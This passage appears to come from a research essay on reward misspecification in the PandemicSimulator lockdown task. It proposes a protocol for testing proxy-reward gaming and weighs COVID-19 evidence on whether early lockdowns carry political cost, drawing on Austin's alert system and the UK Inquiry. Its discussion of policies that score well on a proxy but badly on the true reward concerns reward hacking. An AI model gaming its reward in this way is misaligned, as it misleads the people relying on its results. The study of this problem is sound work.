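Scores from these three papers are not directly comparable. Laidlaw and colleagues report unscaled true rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use their 0-to-1 scale and cut off their main plots at −1, which would hide almost half of the shortfall of Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy-trained policy. Liu and colleagues also set the base policy to 0, but measure in standard deviations of reward under that policy. A score of 0.5 therefore means halfway from the base policy to the true-reward result in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' paper, and half a standard deviation above the base policy in Liu and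 colleagues' paper.

### A procedure for running and reporting the test

1. Write down the true reward, the proxy, the run length and the base policy before training. Publish both formulas in full, and list the strategies that the base policy imitates and their proportions.
2. Run the base policy in at least 30 epidemics and score every day with both rewards. Report the correlation as a number, together with the mean and standard deviation of each reward.
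3. Train policies on the proxy and on the true reward with the same algorithm and settings, using at least five random seeds for each. To apply the capability criterion, repeat this for several network sizes.
4. Score all the policies on new epidemics with both rewards. Report the result for every seed as well as the median, and say whether a score is a total or a daily average and whether it includes discounting.
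5. Apply each criterion separately, with a margin chosen in advance. Repeat the base-policy comparison with at least one other base policy.
6. Report each weighted term of the true reward separately.
7. When testing a detector or a remedy, choose its settings without the true reward, then use the true reward once, for the final score. Include some large networks trained on the true reward among the policies that a detector has to judge.

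## Testing the assumption that early restrictions are politically costly

In the lockdown task, Pan and colleagues' larger networks do better than the smaller ones on health and the economy, and do worse only when political cost is also counted. The conclusion that the larger networks failed therefore depends on the assumption that a government loses support if it restricts people before they can see an illness spreading. The COVID-19 pandemic produced a good deal of evidence on this assumption, much of which counts against it.

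### How much the verdict depends on one term

Suppose the true reward *T* equals the proxy reward *P* minus a weight *w* times the political cost *C*. The difference between a large network *L* and a small one *S* is then

*T*(*L*) − *T*(*S*) = [*P*(*L*) − *P*(*S*)] − *w* × [*C*(*L*) − *C*(*S*)]

The first bracket is positive, because the larger network scores better on the proxy. Any fall in true reward must come entirely from the political term. The two networks are equally good at the break-even weight

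*w*\* = [*P*(*L*) − *P*(*S*)] / [*C*(*L*) − *C*(*S*)]

In an example with invented numbers, the large network scores −2 on the proxy and has a political cost of 0.3, while the small network scores −3 and has a political cost of 0.1. If each total is the proxy score minus the weighted political cost, the two networks tie at a weight of 5. The large network has the higher total at a weight of 4 (−3.2 against −3.4) but the lower total at a weight of 10 (−5 against −4). If early restrictions made a government more popular, the large network would have the higher total at every weight.

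Experimenters could report the break-even weight by rescoring their existing runs, without further training. Readers who doubt that early restrictions are politically costly could then see how wrong that assumption would have to be to reverse the result.

The later results depend just as heavily on the political cost term. Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy-trained policy scored 17.3 points below their base policy on the true reward. If it scored at least as well as the base policy on the proxy, as it was trained to do, then its political cost was at least 17.3 points higher.

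### The case for a political cost

Pan and colleagues write in their main text that early restrictions "may foment public unrest", and in a caption they more firmly call the larger network's policy politically unfavourable. Their source is *The political economy of the COVID‐19 pandemic*, in which the economists Boettke and Powell (2021) argue that governments everywhere departed from what standard welfare economics recommends, and ask what incentives led them to do so.

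Boettke and Powell's main complaint is inefficiency, judging by the long extracts from their paper in Conversable Economist's blog post *Political economy of the pandemic response* (2021). Young, healthy people who go out put old and frail people at risk. Boettke and Powell reason that the old and frail should be the ones to avoid this risk, because they give up less by staying at home. Lockdowns put most of the burden on everyone else. Boettke and Powell would rather leave people free to choose their activities and tax each activity according to how much it spreads the virus.

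This is an argument against lockdowns at any time, so it gives no reason to prefer a late one to an early one. On public opinion, the extracts count against the assumption. Boettke and Powell write that politicians and the media kept people so alarmed that the public demanded intervention. If so, a government that imposed early restrictions would have been meeting that demand.

A better argument for the premise is that voters who judge by what they see could punish a government for locking down early, even when that was the better decision. When an early lockdown works, few people fall ill and nobody can identify the people it saved, but everyone can see the closed schools and lost wages. A government that waits until hospitals are full has a visible reason for its restrictions, even though its delay made them necessary.

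Politicians seem to consider voters when they decide on restrictions. In *The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in US States*, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2022) found that the nearness of an election played an important part in early state decisions, which they took as a sign that politicians were thinking of their careers. But this is evidence of how politicians expected voters to react, and they may have been wrong. The reaction they expected also seems to differ by party, since among states with an election due, Republican ones had shorter and milder lockdowns than Democratic ones.

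There is also evidence that the public's patience and trust declined. *Policy choices and compliance behavior in pandemic times* describes how countries with similar infection rates adopted very different restrictions while their leaders argued publicly about the right course. It argues that this made people doubt their leaders' competence, so their compliance came to depend mostly on their own economic and personal incentives. *Public Health Policy as Public Choice Failure*, a law article, contends that American officials gave in to a "pandemic-weary public" on vaccines, masks and ventilation, to the detriment of long-term welfare.

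China probably provides the clearest example of unrest over strict restrictions when little illness was visible. In November 2022, after almost three years of a policy that kept infections very low by locking down at the first sign of an outbreak, protests broke out in several large cities. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. This case fits Pan and colleagues' premise well, except that the protests came after years of restrictions, whereas the simulated town's epidemic lasts a few months.

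### What lockdowns did to support in spring 2020

The best direct evidence on the first lockdowns comes from a survey that happened to be running when they began. *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses answers collected between 2 March and 3 April from about 1,000 adults in each of 15 Western European countries. Seven of those countries (Italy, Spain, Austria, France, Denmark, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands) locked down during that time. The survey firm sent invitations in batches, so some people answered before their country's lockdown and others after it, more or less by chance. The two groups were similar in age, education and political outlook, so it is reasonable to attribute the difference in their political support to the lockdown.

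After lockdown, the share of people intending to vote for the party of the prime minister or president rose by a little over 4 percentage points, and the share intending to vote for any governing party rose by about 6 points. Trust in government rose by 2.4 to 3.2% of the full scale, or roughly a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, and satisfaction with democracy rose by a similar proportion. When Bol and colleagues assigned false lockdown dates at random 1,000 times, the effect almost always disappeared.

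They also tested school closures and workplace closures in place of full lockdowns, and found no effect on support. The simulated town's restrictions resemble these closures, since its stages close schools and then offices but never order healthy people to stay at home. On this evidence, the town's restrictions would cause almost no immediate loss of political support.

The survey still doesn't settle whether people mind restrictions more when they see no illness. Bol and colleagues' statistical model includes one term for the lockdown and another for the number of deaths. The premise is about how the two combine, so testing it would take a third:

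support = α + β × lockdown + γ × deaths + δ × (lockdown × deaths) + other factors

In this version, β is the effect of a lockdown in a country with no deaths, and δ is the extra support a lockdown gains with each death. If the premise is right, β should be negative and δ positive. Without the combined term, the study gives only an average effect across countries at very different points in the epidemic. Italy had recorded more than a thousand deaths when its lockdown began, while Austria and Denmark had recorded only a few. But the average stayed much the same when the researchers left out each country in turn, so Italy alone doesn't explain it.

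Bol and colleagues think that people judged the lockdowns necessary and rewarded the governments responsible. They found little sign of a general rallying around leaders as the crisis worsened, since support did not rise significantly with time or with deaths. People infected before a lockdown were still filling hospitals a week or two after it began, so nobody could yet have seen it work, and people must have been rewarding the decision rather than its results.

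Local illness may also have mattered less than the premise implies. Austrians and Danes had watched hospitals overflow in Italy before their own were under any strain. The simulated town has no neighbours and no outside news, so its public can learn of an epidemic only from the town's own figures. An early lockdown there might well seem unjustified, but real populations usually have other evidence of the danger, at least when the virus arrives from somewhere else.

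New Zealand came closest to the simulated case. Its government began a national lockdown in late March 2020, before anyone in the country had died of COVID-19. Sibley and colleagues found that satisfaction with the government and trust in it rose during the first 18 days. That October, the governing Labour Party won half of all votes. There is little evidence that the early lockdown hurt the government politically in the first year, but New Zealand is a remote island state whose prime minister was already popular, so other countries might not have had the same result.

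### Support over later waves

All of these surveys cover days or weeks, and Bol and colleagues claim only a short-term effect. Over the following two years, restrictions returned with each new wave, economic damage accumulated, and the public grew more impatient in several countries where the first lockdown had been popular.

New Zealand's later record is also more mixed. In August 2021 the country locked down again after detecting a single case, and Auckland, its largest city, then spent more than three months under restrictions. Labour's share of the vote fell to 27% in 2023, but prices had risen sharply by then and the party had changed its leader, so the fall does not show how many votes the lockdowns lost it. The Auckland lockdown shows that restrictions imposed early can still last for months, especially against a more contagious variant.

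In Britain, trust also suffered for reasons unrelated to timing. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* (2025) reports that the "Stay at Home" campaign effectively maximized compliance in the first lockdown. Later, complicated rules that differed between the four nations left people unsure what they were allowed to do, and allegations that ministers and advisers had broken the rules undermined confidence in the government. A political term calculated from the lockdown stage and hospital numbers would not reflect either problem.

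This evidence suggests at least three things people might resent, and they lead to different rankings of the same lockdowns. The predictions in the table are based on reasoning alone.

| What people resent | Early, short lockdown | Late, long lockdown | Lockdown that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions without visible illness | High cost | Low cost | High cost |
| Time spent under restrictions | Low cost | Higher cost | Highest cost |
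| Deaths the government could have prevented | Low cost | High cost | Low cost |

Pan and colleagues' true reward matches the assumption in the first row. The surveys from 2020 give that assumption little support, and the later weariness and the Chinese protests fit the second row at least as well. If the second row is right, the larger network should gain politically from restricting early, provided its average stage over the whole run is lower. The policy Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, which keeps restrictions high even when infections are low, does badly under two of the three rows.

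### The timing of Britain's first lockdown

Public support for early restrictions matters more if acting early makes a large difference. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK's public Covid-19 Inquiry, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" in her November 2025 statement on the *Module 2 Report*. The UK introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

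The estimate comes from modelling, and such an effect follows the same arithmetic as in the simulated town. If deaths over the whole wave are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown begins, a 48% reduction means that infections grew about 1.9-fold during the week of delay.

Hallett also thinks that earlier action could have meant less restriction. If the milder measures of 16 March had come sooner, when there were fewer cases, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. She makes a similar point about the autumn, when a short "circuit breaker" lockdown might have shortened or prevented England's second national one. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures, so cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but waited until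 23 October to impose a two-week "firebreak", which Hallett judges too late to have slowed the virus much.

She thinks lockdowns should be a last resort because of the harm they did to children, mental health and the economy. She argues that governments can avoid them by acting sooner. Pan and colleagues' larger network does something close to this.

An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced mortality, and called its conclusion predetermined. The figure of 23,000 depends on assumptions about what people would have done anyway. Many had begun to avoid crowds before the law required it, and Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt found suggestive evidence that voluntary caution and official restrictions reinforce each other, which makes the effect of the law hard to isolate. The comparisons between the four nations are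 also observational. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because when infections double in days, any delay leaves more people ill.

The Inquiry's finding also does not support imposing restrictions in a town that looks healthy. By the Inquiry's account, a lockdown on 16 March would have come three days after it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates and that hospitals might be overwhelmed. Many people had not yet seen these warning signs for themselves.

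Britain's delay is also relevant to the political term. In *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*, Wood (2020) reported for the Independent that the government had held back partly because it feared people would tire of the rules. Robert West, a psychologist in the group advising the government on behaviour, said that no such phenomenon exists in behavioural science. Hallett's (2025) full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, cites the advice on behavioural fatigue as an example of a lack of accountability, because several teams were advising on behaviour at once.

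Behavioural fatigue differs from Pan and colleagues' premise because it concerns how long restrictions last, not whether people can see the illness. But both imply that governments should wait before imposing restrictions. If Wood's account is right, a doubtful theory of public patience contributed to a delay that the Inquiry considers deadly. If a similar theory were built into the true reward, a program trained on that reward could make the same mistake, and the delay would be scored as a success.

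### Whether the early lockdown is a failure

If early restrictions save lives, shorten lockdowns and reduce support only slightly, then the larger network learned the better public policy, and the designers' term for political cost is wrong.

Defenders of the experiment can reply that it was meant to measure the effect of a missing reward term, not to test a theory of politics. That takes only a stated true reward and a proxy that omits part of it. Some designers might want to avoid restricting people who see no illness, regardless of public opinion, and the experiment shows how well a program trained without a term for that goal would meet it.

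The measurements don't depend on whether early restrictions are politically costly in reality. The gap between proxy and true reward would still exist, and it would still have widened as networks grew. Comparisons between remedies also remain valid, because a method that recovers a missing term should do so whether or not the term describes real politics.

It does not protect the claim that the behaviour would be harmful in the real world. If the true reward penalized restrictions on even-numbered days, a program trained without that term would lose true reward, perhaps a great deal, and more capable programs might lose more. That result would be sound, but nobody would worry about it. Pan and colleagues' result is more interesting because a real government might care about political cost, and they say they chose their environments to reflect real-world constraints. Because the argument relies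 partly on the term being realistic, evidence about real politics can strengthen or weaken it.

A second, stronger defence of calling the proxy flawed is that nobody knew in early 2020 how people would react to being confined. A program trained without a political term would have locked down just as early whether the public was grateful or about to riot, so its success with a grateful public would have been luck. A reward that omits public reaction is therefore unreliable even if the reaction turns out to be favourable. This defence still leaves open whether a particular early lockdown did any harm.

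The experiment shows that training on a reward without the political term lowered the score on a reward that included it. The claim that a more capable program chose a worse lockdown also needs evidence that the simulated public resembles a real one, and surveys from 2020 mostly suggest that it doesn't.

### A goal in itself or a constraint

It is also unclear why the true reward should include political cost. Political cost could be worth avoiding for its own sake, or it could matter because of what resentful people do.

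If avoiding early restrictions is treated as a goal in itself, it matters whose goal it is. If the concern is the loss of liberty, which Hallett counts heavily against lockdowns, that loss is much the same whether or not anyone can see the illness, and the penalty for each stage could already cover it. If the concern is the risk to politicians' careers, many people would say that it doesn't belong in a true reward. *Public Health Policy as Public Choice Failure* treats officials' sensitivity to a weary public as what went wrong. A third possible concern is that people are entitled to see the reasons for rules that confine them. That is a respectable value, but a government could serve it by publishing and explaining its test results, without waiting for the hospital to fill.

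Political cost would constrain lockdown policy mainly by reducing compliance. People who resent the rules or distrust the government are less likely to follow the rules, which helps the virus spread. *Satisfaction with pandemic management and compliance with public health measures* uses a survey of German households and finds that people who were satisfied with the handling of the crisis complied more. It concludes that satisfaction makes mild measures more effective and so can make stricter ones unnecessary.

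A rough calculation with the town's own settings shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that people who ignore the rules go back to their normal number of contacts, and leave aside the closures. If *d* is the social distancing value of a stage and *c* is the share of the time that people comply, contacts fall to

1 − *d* × *c*

of their normal level. At stage 4, where *d* is 0.7, compliance of 99% reduces contacts to 31% of normal. If compliance dropped to 71%, contacts would rise to 50% of normal, the same as at stage 3 with 99% compliance. The government would be paying for the strictest stage and getting the distancing of the one below.

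Compliance in the simulated town is fixed at 0.99 an hour, so residents don't become less willing to obey as a lockdown continues. This makes long lockdowns look more effective than they would be among people who tire of them. A policy trained in the simulator could therefore fail in a real town even if the reward were complete. Adding a political term to the reward doesn't solve this problem, because the simulated residents would still comply at the same rate however much they resented the restrictions.

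If resentment did reduce compliance, the health term would reflect much of the political damage. Restrictions that people ignored would lead to more infections, so a program trained only on health and the economy would learn to avoid them. Omitting the political term would then matter less, and might not matter at all.

Experimenters could test this by training policies on the same two-part proxy in three versions of the town. The first would keep compliance fixed. The second would let compliance fall with each week under restrictions and recover after reopening. The third would lower it only when restrictions are strict and the hospital is empty, as Pan and colleagues' premise implies. If policies in the third version still locked down early and kept infections low, early restriction would be worth the political damage even if the premise is correct. If they learned to wait, leaving political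 damage out of the proxy would have been largely harmless, because the program could learn the public's reaction from the course of the epidemic.

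## Comparing the health and economic terms with real decision tools

Lauren Meyers and Spencer Fox, who helped write the PandemicSimulator papers, also helped design the alert system that guided COVID-19 restrictions in Austin, Texas, from May 2020. Like the simulator, the alert system had stages, relied on hospital data and was meant to protect hospitals at the lowest economic cost. The Austin system is the closest real comparison for every reward term except political cost.

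### Austin's alert system

*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) is an early analysis requested by Austin's mayor and the county judge, who heads the county government in Texas. It modelled a metropolitan area of 2.2 million people that could switch between a lockdown, which reduced transmission by 90%, and a relaxed state, which reduced it by 40%. A lockdown began when the seven-day average of COVID-19 hospital admissions rose above a trigger. It ended when the average fell below the trigger and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the available beds.

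The researchers searched for the triggers that required the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of exceeding hospital capacity at 1% or less. The best triggers were 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, which led to an average of 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. A more cautious trigger of 50 would have added more than 150 days.

Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, extended the method to four stages, from blue (the mildest) through yellow and orange to red (a stay-at-home order). Their problem can be written as

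minimize the expected sum of *c*(stage) over all days,
with at least a 95% probability that intensive care never exceeds capacity

where the daily cost *c* is 1 for blue, 10 for yellow, 100 for orange and 1,000 for red. The city had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks. With 331 intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients, the best triggers for yellow, orange and red were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. The team then simulated 300 new epidemics under these triggers and under four alternatives.

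| Alert system | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimized for intensive care | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimized for intensive care | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, optimized for all hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| French thresholds, based on intensive-care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard thresholds, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

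The French thresholds did worse than Austin's on both measures. Intensive-care beds fill late in an outbreak, so a government that waits for them to fill locks down late and stays locked down longer. The comparison favours Austin's triggers because the team optimized them in the same model it used for scoring. Even so, the comparison shows how much the choice of warning sign matters.

Yang and colleagues chose hospital admissions because case counts rise and fall with the amount of testing, and deaths come weeks after infection. In November 2021, Arslan, Morton and colleagues considered reported cases as an additional indicator in *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System*.

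The orange trigger comes early. If admissions held at 20 a day and patients stayed about eleven days, as in the Austin data used for the simulator, about 220 people would be in hospital, filling 15% of the city's 1,500 COVID-19 beds. Restrictions at this stage could include a mask mandate and a ban on indoor dining. Pan and colleagues' political term might well penalize such a step, but Austin showed its admissions and triggers on a public dashboard, so residents could see that a restriction was coming and why.

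In October 2020 the hospitals reduced their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The team lowered the triggers for orange and red. Austin entered the red stage on 23 December and left it 48 days later, on 9 February. Intensive-care patients peaked at just under 200. The 90% range in the original projection was 0 to 16 days in red, although that projection was based on 331 beds.

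By March 2021 Austin's county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas and 120 in Houston's county. The Austin area also spent fewer days under state-ordered winter restrictions than any other of the state's 22 hospital regions. In Northwestern Engineering's *Alert System Linked to Operational Hospitals, Shorter Lockdowns, Lives Saved* (2021), Meyers credits the alert system with protecting hospitals and limiting economic damage. The figures are consistent with that, but they can't separate the system's effect from that of differences in age, wealth and behaviour between cities.

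### A hard limit or a weighted penalty

The original simulator reward penalizes hospital overflow, so a learned policy may let the hospital overflow if this avoids enough restrictions. Austin's planners instead set a limit on the chance of overflow. They would reject a set of triggers with a 6% chance, however few restrictions it needed, and they would see no benefit in reducing a 4% chance to 1%.

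The limit also doesn't account for the size of an overflow. A simulated epidemic with one patient too many for one day counts the same as one with hundreds too many for a month. The simulator's penalty is better in this respect because it grows with every patient who goes without a bed.

But a hard limit makes errors in the stage costs less harmful. Doubling all four of Yang and colleagues' costs would not have changed their best triggers, because their objective includes only those costs. Doubling the simulator's stage costs would halve the weight of each patient above capacity relative to restrictions, and a different lockdown might then score best.

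The ratios between stages still matter, and they differ greatly between the two systems. A day in Austin's red stage costs ten times as much as a day in orange, while the simulator's daily penalty for stage 4 is only about one and a half times the penalty for stage 3. Suppose that 20 days of the strictest stage or 40 days of the one below would protect the hospital equally well. Leaving aside the penalty for changing stage, the short, strict lockdown lowers the original reward by 2 and the longer, milder one lowers it by 2.6, so the strict one scores better. With Austin's costs, the milder one is much better, at 4,000 instead of 20,000. Yang and colleagues give no economic measurements to support the factor of ten, so neither set of ratios should count as the correct one.

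Experimenters can choose the weight on hospital overflow by first setting a limit on how often overflow may occur. For example, they could train policies with several weights and keep the smallest weight at which no more than 5% of simulated epidemics exceed hospital capacity. A hospital director could reasonably judge whether a 5% risk is acceptable, but would struggle to choose between weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

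Somebody still has to choose the risk limit. Duque and colleagues allowed a 1% risk of exceeding total hospital capacity, and Yang and colleagues allowed a 5% risk of exceeding intensive-care capacity. The number of beds is also uncertain in practice. Austin's estimate of its intensive-care capacity, for example, fell by 40%. In the simulator, the number is fixed at ten beds for 1,000 people. Austin had about one-fourteenth as many beds per person for COVID-19 patients in June 2020, a ratio that would give the simulated town less than one bed.

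Even Austin's objective covers only part of what the city valued. Yang and colleagues designed it during a national dispute over reopening and wanted goals that the city, state and federal governments could all accept. Almost everyone agreed on keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed and keeping restrictions short. An objective chosen for broad agreement may leave out goals that people care about but disagree on.

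### From hospital beds to deaths and lasting illness

A government can protect its hospitals and still have many deaths. Duque and colleagues projected three futures for Austin up to September 2021.

| Plan | Days of lockdown | Expected deaths | Hospital capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown throughout | 555 | 81 | never exceeded |
| Lockdowns triggered by admissions | 135 | 2,929 | very probably not exceeded |
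| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957 | exceeded by 80% |

In the projection, the triggered lockdowns prevented a surge that would have left about 23,000 patients without critical care, but expected deaths fell by only 28. One reason is that the projection left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which could have been considerable. The other is that the lockdowns slowed the epidemic without stopping it, and the team expected 79% of the population to have been infected by October 2021. They say the strategy is not designed to minimize illness and death.

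The original simulator reward has the same gap. The later reward counts every infection equally, although in the simulator a symptomatic person aged 65 or over is about 360 times as likely to need a hospital bed as a symptomatic child.

Austin's projections depended heavily on who caught the virus. Duque and colleagues assumed that the city would reduce transmission to high-risk people by 95%. When they lowered this to 80%, expected deaths rose from 2,929 to 6,527, and the days of lockdown needed to protect hospitals rose from 135 to 346. The government in PandemicSimulator can do little to protect high-risk people specifically, and a reward based on infection counts wouldn't reward it for doing so.

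Counting deaths would be more direct, but it raises the question of whether all deaths should count equally. Experimenters could instead count life-years lost, meaning the years that the people who died would otherwise have lived. Suppose one lockdown leads to ten deaths among people with eight years left, and another to three deaths among people with forty years left. The first causes more deaths, but the second loses more life-years (120 against 80). Some people object that counting life-years gives old people's lives less value. Experimenters could report both measures, because the simulator records the age of everyone who dies.

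Long-term illness is harder to add because people who survive the infection in the simulator recover completely. In reality, some people stay ill for months after COVID-19, including some who never needed a hospital. An infection count gives some weight to this harm by penalizing mild cases, whereas the overflow term gives it none. This is a good reason to prefer the infection count, even though it is a poor guide to deaths.

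### The cost of a lockdown

In the simulator, the economic cost of a day depends only on that day's stage. The sixtieth day at stage 3 costs the same as the first, and the cost ends when the stage ends. Real businesses may survive two weeks of closure but fail after two months, and not everyone who loses a job gets it back as soon as businesses reopen.

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring these losses. It applied the AI Economist, a Salesforce Research system that trains simulated governments to set economic policy, to the US pandemic. The model predicts each state's unemployment from its past changes in restrictions, so the effect of a lockdown continues after it ends. It then counts about $321 of output a day for each person working and adds any federal payments.

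The model also treats a further loss as worse when output is already low. If *x* is output as a share of its normal level, its value is

2 − 1/*x*

A fall from 100% to 90% of normal output reduces this value by 0.11, from 90% to 80% by 0.14, and from 80% to 70% by 0.18. The simulator's stage costs also rise more steeply at stricter stages, but they don't depend on how much a town has already lost.

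Output leaves out schooling. Lost lessons barely affect output in the same year, but they may lower children's earnings for decades, and a simulator run lasts only 120 days. A government that valued schooling highly might close offices first and schools last, but the fixed order of the simulator's stages doesn't allow this, whatever the reward.

The simulator also assigns no economic cost to an uncontrolled epidemic. Real people stay away from shops and restaurants when they are afraid of infection, even without an order, and sick people miss work. Trott and colleagues cite Brzezinski, Van Dijcke and Kecht (2020), who used location data from the United States to estimate that imposing lockdowns cost the economy less overall than staying open. The model by Trott and colleagues removes a tenth of infected people from the workforce, but it has no separate term for voluntary caution.

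Leaving out these losses makes late restrictions look better than they should. Both the true reward and the proxy leave them out, so the omission can't by itself create a gap between the two. But if the rewards counted the economic damage from illness, a policy that prevented more illness by locking down early would have a larger advantage on health and the economy. Political cost would then need a greater weight for that policy to count as a failure.

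### The cost of changing the rules

Each change of stage lowers the original reward by 0.02, so changing stage every day for 120 days would lower it by 2.4, as much as 24 days at stage 4. But a single change has little effect on the reward, and the penalty is the same whether the government announces the change a month ahead or overnight.

Real planners have used waiting periods instead. Austin's minimum of two weeks per stage would allow at most eight changes in 120 days. Trott and colleagues let each simulated state change its restrictions at most once every 28 days, and let the federal government adjust its payments only every 90 days.

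These rules wouldn't transfer directly to the simulated town. Its government moves one stage at a time, so with a two-week wait between moves it would take 42 days to get from its first restriction to stage 4. An unrestricted epidemic there peaks around day 25, so experimenters who add a waiting period should let the government skip stages.

Communities also need time to respond to a new rule, and Duque and colleagues warn that their projections ignore this delay. Austin lowered its triggers in October 2020 but kept the change quiet until admissions began to rise, to avoid undermining public trust. It then announced the change with enough time to build support. In PandemicSimulator, residents respond to a new stage at once and never misunderstand it. Britain's experience with complicated and changing rules suggests that confusion can do real harm, but neither reward includes that harm.

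### Vaccines and who bears the losses

Kompella and colleagues left out vaccines and assumed that survival rates would stay constant. Without a vaccine or better treatment, postponing an infection has little value unless it keeps hospitals from overflowing. If a vaccine is on the way, a lockdown can protect people until they are immune, and some of them will never catch the virus.

Trott and colleagues' model delivers 3,000 vaccinations per million people a day from January 2021. At that rate, the simulated town would vaccinate three people a day, or 360 of its 1,000 residents over a whole run. Vaccination would make early restrictions more valuable under any reward that penalizes infections. Testing an early lockdown in towns with and without a vaccine would help show whether it is wise or only delays the wave.

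Both versions of the reward measure the town's total harm, regardless of who suffers it. A lockdown that costs all 1,000 residents 1% of their income has the same total cost as one that costs 50 residents 20%. If the formula 2 − 1/*x* were applied to each person's income, the concentrated loss would be about a quarter worse. Trott and colleagues apply the formula to whole states and acknowledge that their model treats unemployment and illness as affecting everyone in the same way.

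A real government can also compensate people for their losses. Federal payments in Trott and colleagues' model can reach $55 per person per day, which makes strict measures easier for states to bear. The simulated town has no such payments, so its government can reduce economic harm only by reopening.

### What the simulator's designers asked of real users

In 2021 Capobianco and colleagues repeated the advice to replace the arbitrary stage costs with estimates of real ones. Under the 2020 ethics statement, anyone using the simulator for real decisions would also have to calibrate it to local conditions and limit the government's actions to those that local officials can take, and policymakers would need to know the model's assumptions before drawing conclusions from it.

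Austin's experience shows how much work this involves. Its task force included the mayor, the local health authority and leaders of all the area's hospitals. The modelling team checked their assumptions every week and recalculated the best triggers as behaviour changed. Texas also limited the city's powers, making it relax several restrictions on 1 May 2020, so the mayor could not then have followed a learned policy that kept offices closed.

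Duque and colleagues, who developed Austin's system, also wanted its triggers to "guide rather than dictate policy". They gave the example of an outbreak in a single nursing home, which could push admissions above the trigger without any wider spread. City leaders could then reasonably delay a lockdown. A learned policy that acts directly on daily totals leaves no room for this judgement.

### Inferring the weights from what governments did

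Instead of choosing weights themselves, researchers can try to infer them from past decisions. Trott and colleagues did this for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. They defined each state's welfare as

*F* = α*H* + (1 − α)*E*

where *H* is a health index based on deaths, *E* is an economic index and α is the weight on health. With the fewest possible restrictions *H* is 0 and *E* is 1, and with the most *H* is 1 and *E* is 0.

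The researchers ran each state's real restrictions through their model to find its *H* and *E*. They then assumed that the best achievable combinations follow a curve, *E* = (1 − *H*)*ˣ*, and chose *x* so that the curve passed through the state's result. If the state picked the best point on this curve for its own priorities, its weight must satisfy

α/(1 − α) = *x*(1 − *H*)*ˣ*⁻¹

For example, a state with *H* = 0.6 and *E* = 0.7 has *x* of about 0.39 and α of about 0.41, so it appears to put slightly more weight on the economy than on health.

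The researchers then trained simulated governments with these weights. Compared with the real measures, the learned policies were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. They led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Welfare rose by 4.7% at the federal level and improved in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. Federal payments fell from $630 billion to an average of $35 billion, which partly explains why the states gained less.

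These results, from a different model with a more realistic economy, give some support to acting early. But the researchers had fitted the model to data from throughout 2020, so the learned policies benefited from knowledge that no government had in March. On data from 2021, the model accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and only 35% of the variation in deaths.

The main weakness of the inferred weights is the assumption that governments chose well by their own priorities. A state that locked down late because it lacked tests looks the same as one that cared little about health, and a governor's fear of losing an election becomes part of the state's apparent priorities. The curve also can't explain choices where *H* and *E* add up to less than 1, because *x* is then greater than 1 and no weight makes the state's choice the best point on its curve.

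The method's results also conflict with its assumption that the real measures were the best available for each state's priorities, because the learned policies did better by those priorities in most states. Trott and colleagues recommend that future users state their priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

Austin's choice of triggered lockdowns over a permanent one is weak evidence of how the city valued lives, because Duque and colleagues had set the permanent lockdown aside on the assumption that it was unattainable. In Austin's projections, moving to a permanent lockdown would have added 420 days of lockdown and prevented 2,848 deaths, or 6.8 deaths per extra day. Given that assumption, the ratio doesn't show that Austin valued avoiding a day of lockdown more than saving six lives.

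### Learning policies for many tradeoffs

Researchers can also postpone the choice of weights. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* looks for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. A single neural network takes the state of the epidemic and the desired balance of infections, deaths and economic cost as inputs, then sets closures, quarantine and vaccination each on a scale from 0 to 10.

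With a balanced priority, the network kept all three measures below 3 throughout the 50-day run. When the priority was to stop infections, it acted aggressively at the start and eased off as cases fell. When only the economy mattered, it did nothing, and infections rose sharply.

The economic term is a hand-written formula that adds the closure level to a quarantine cost, which grows with the share of people infected. The researchers acknowledge that they did not calibrate it to real costs. If the formula is wrong, every tradeoff calculated with it is wrong too. The runs are also too short to show most second waves or lasting economic damage.

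For the simulated town, the method would be most useful for checking the true reward. Experimenters could treat infections, restrictions and political cost as separate goals, then report the range of weights for which an early lockdown is the best choice. Readers who disagree with the chosen weights could still use the result.

The choice of reward terms is just as important in models of individual behaviour. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025) compared five reward designs for one simulated person trying to avoid infection. Removing the explicit reward for taking precautions from the best design made the person catch the disease sooner.

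### How closely each term matches

| Term | Simulator version | Real counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
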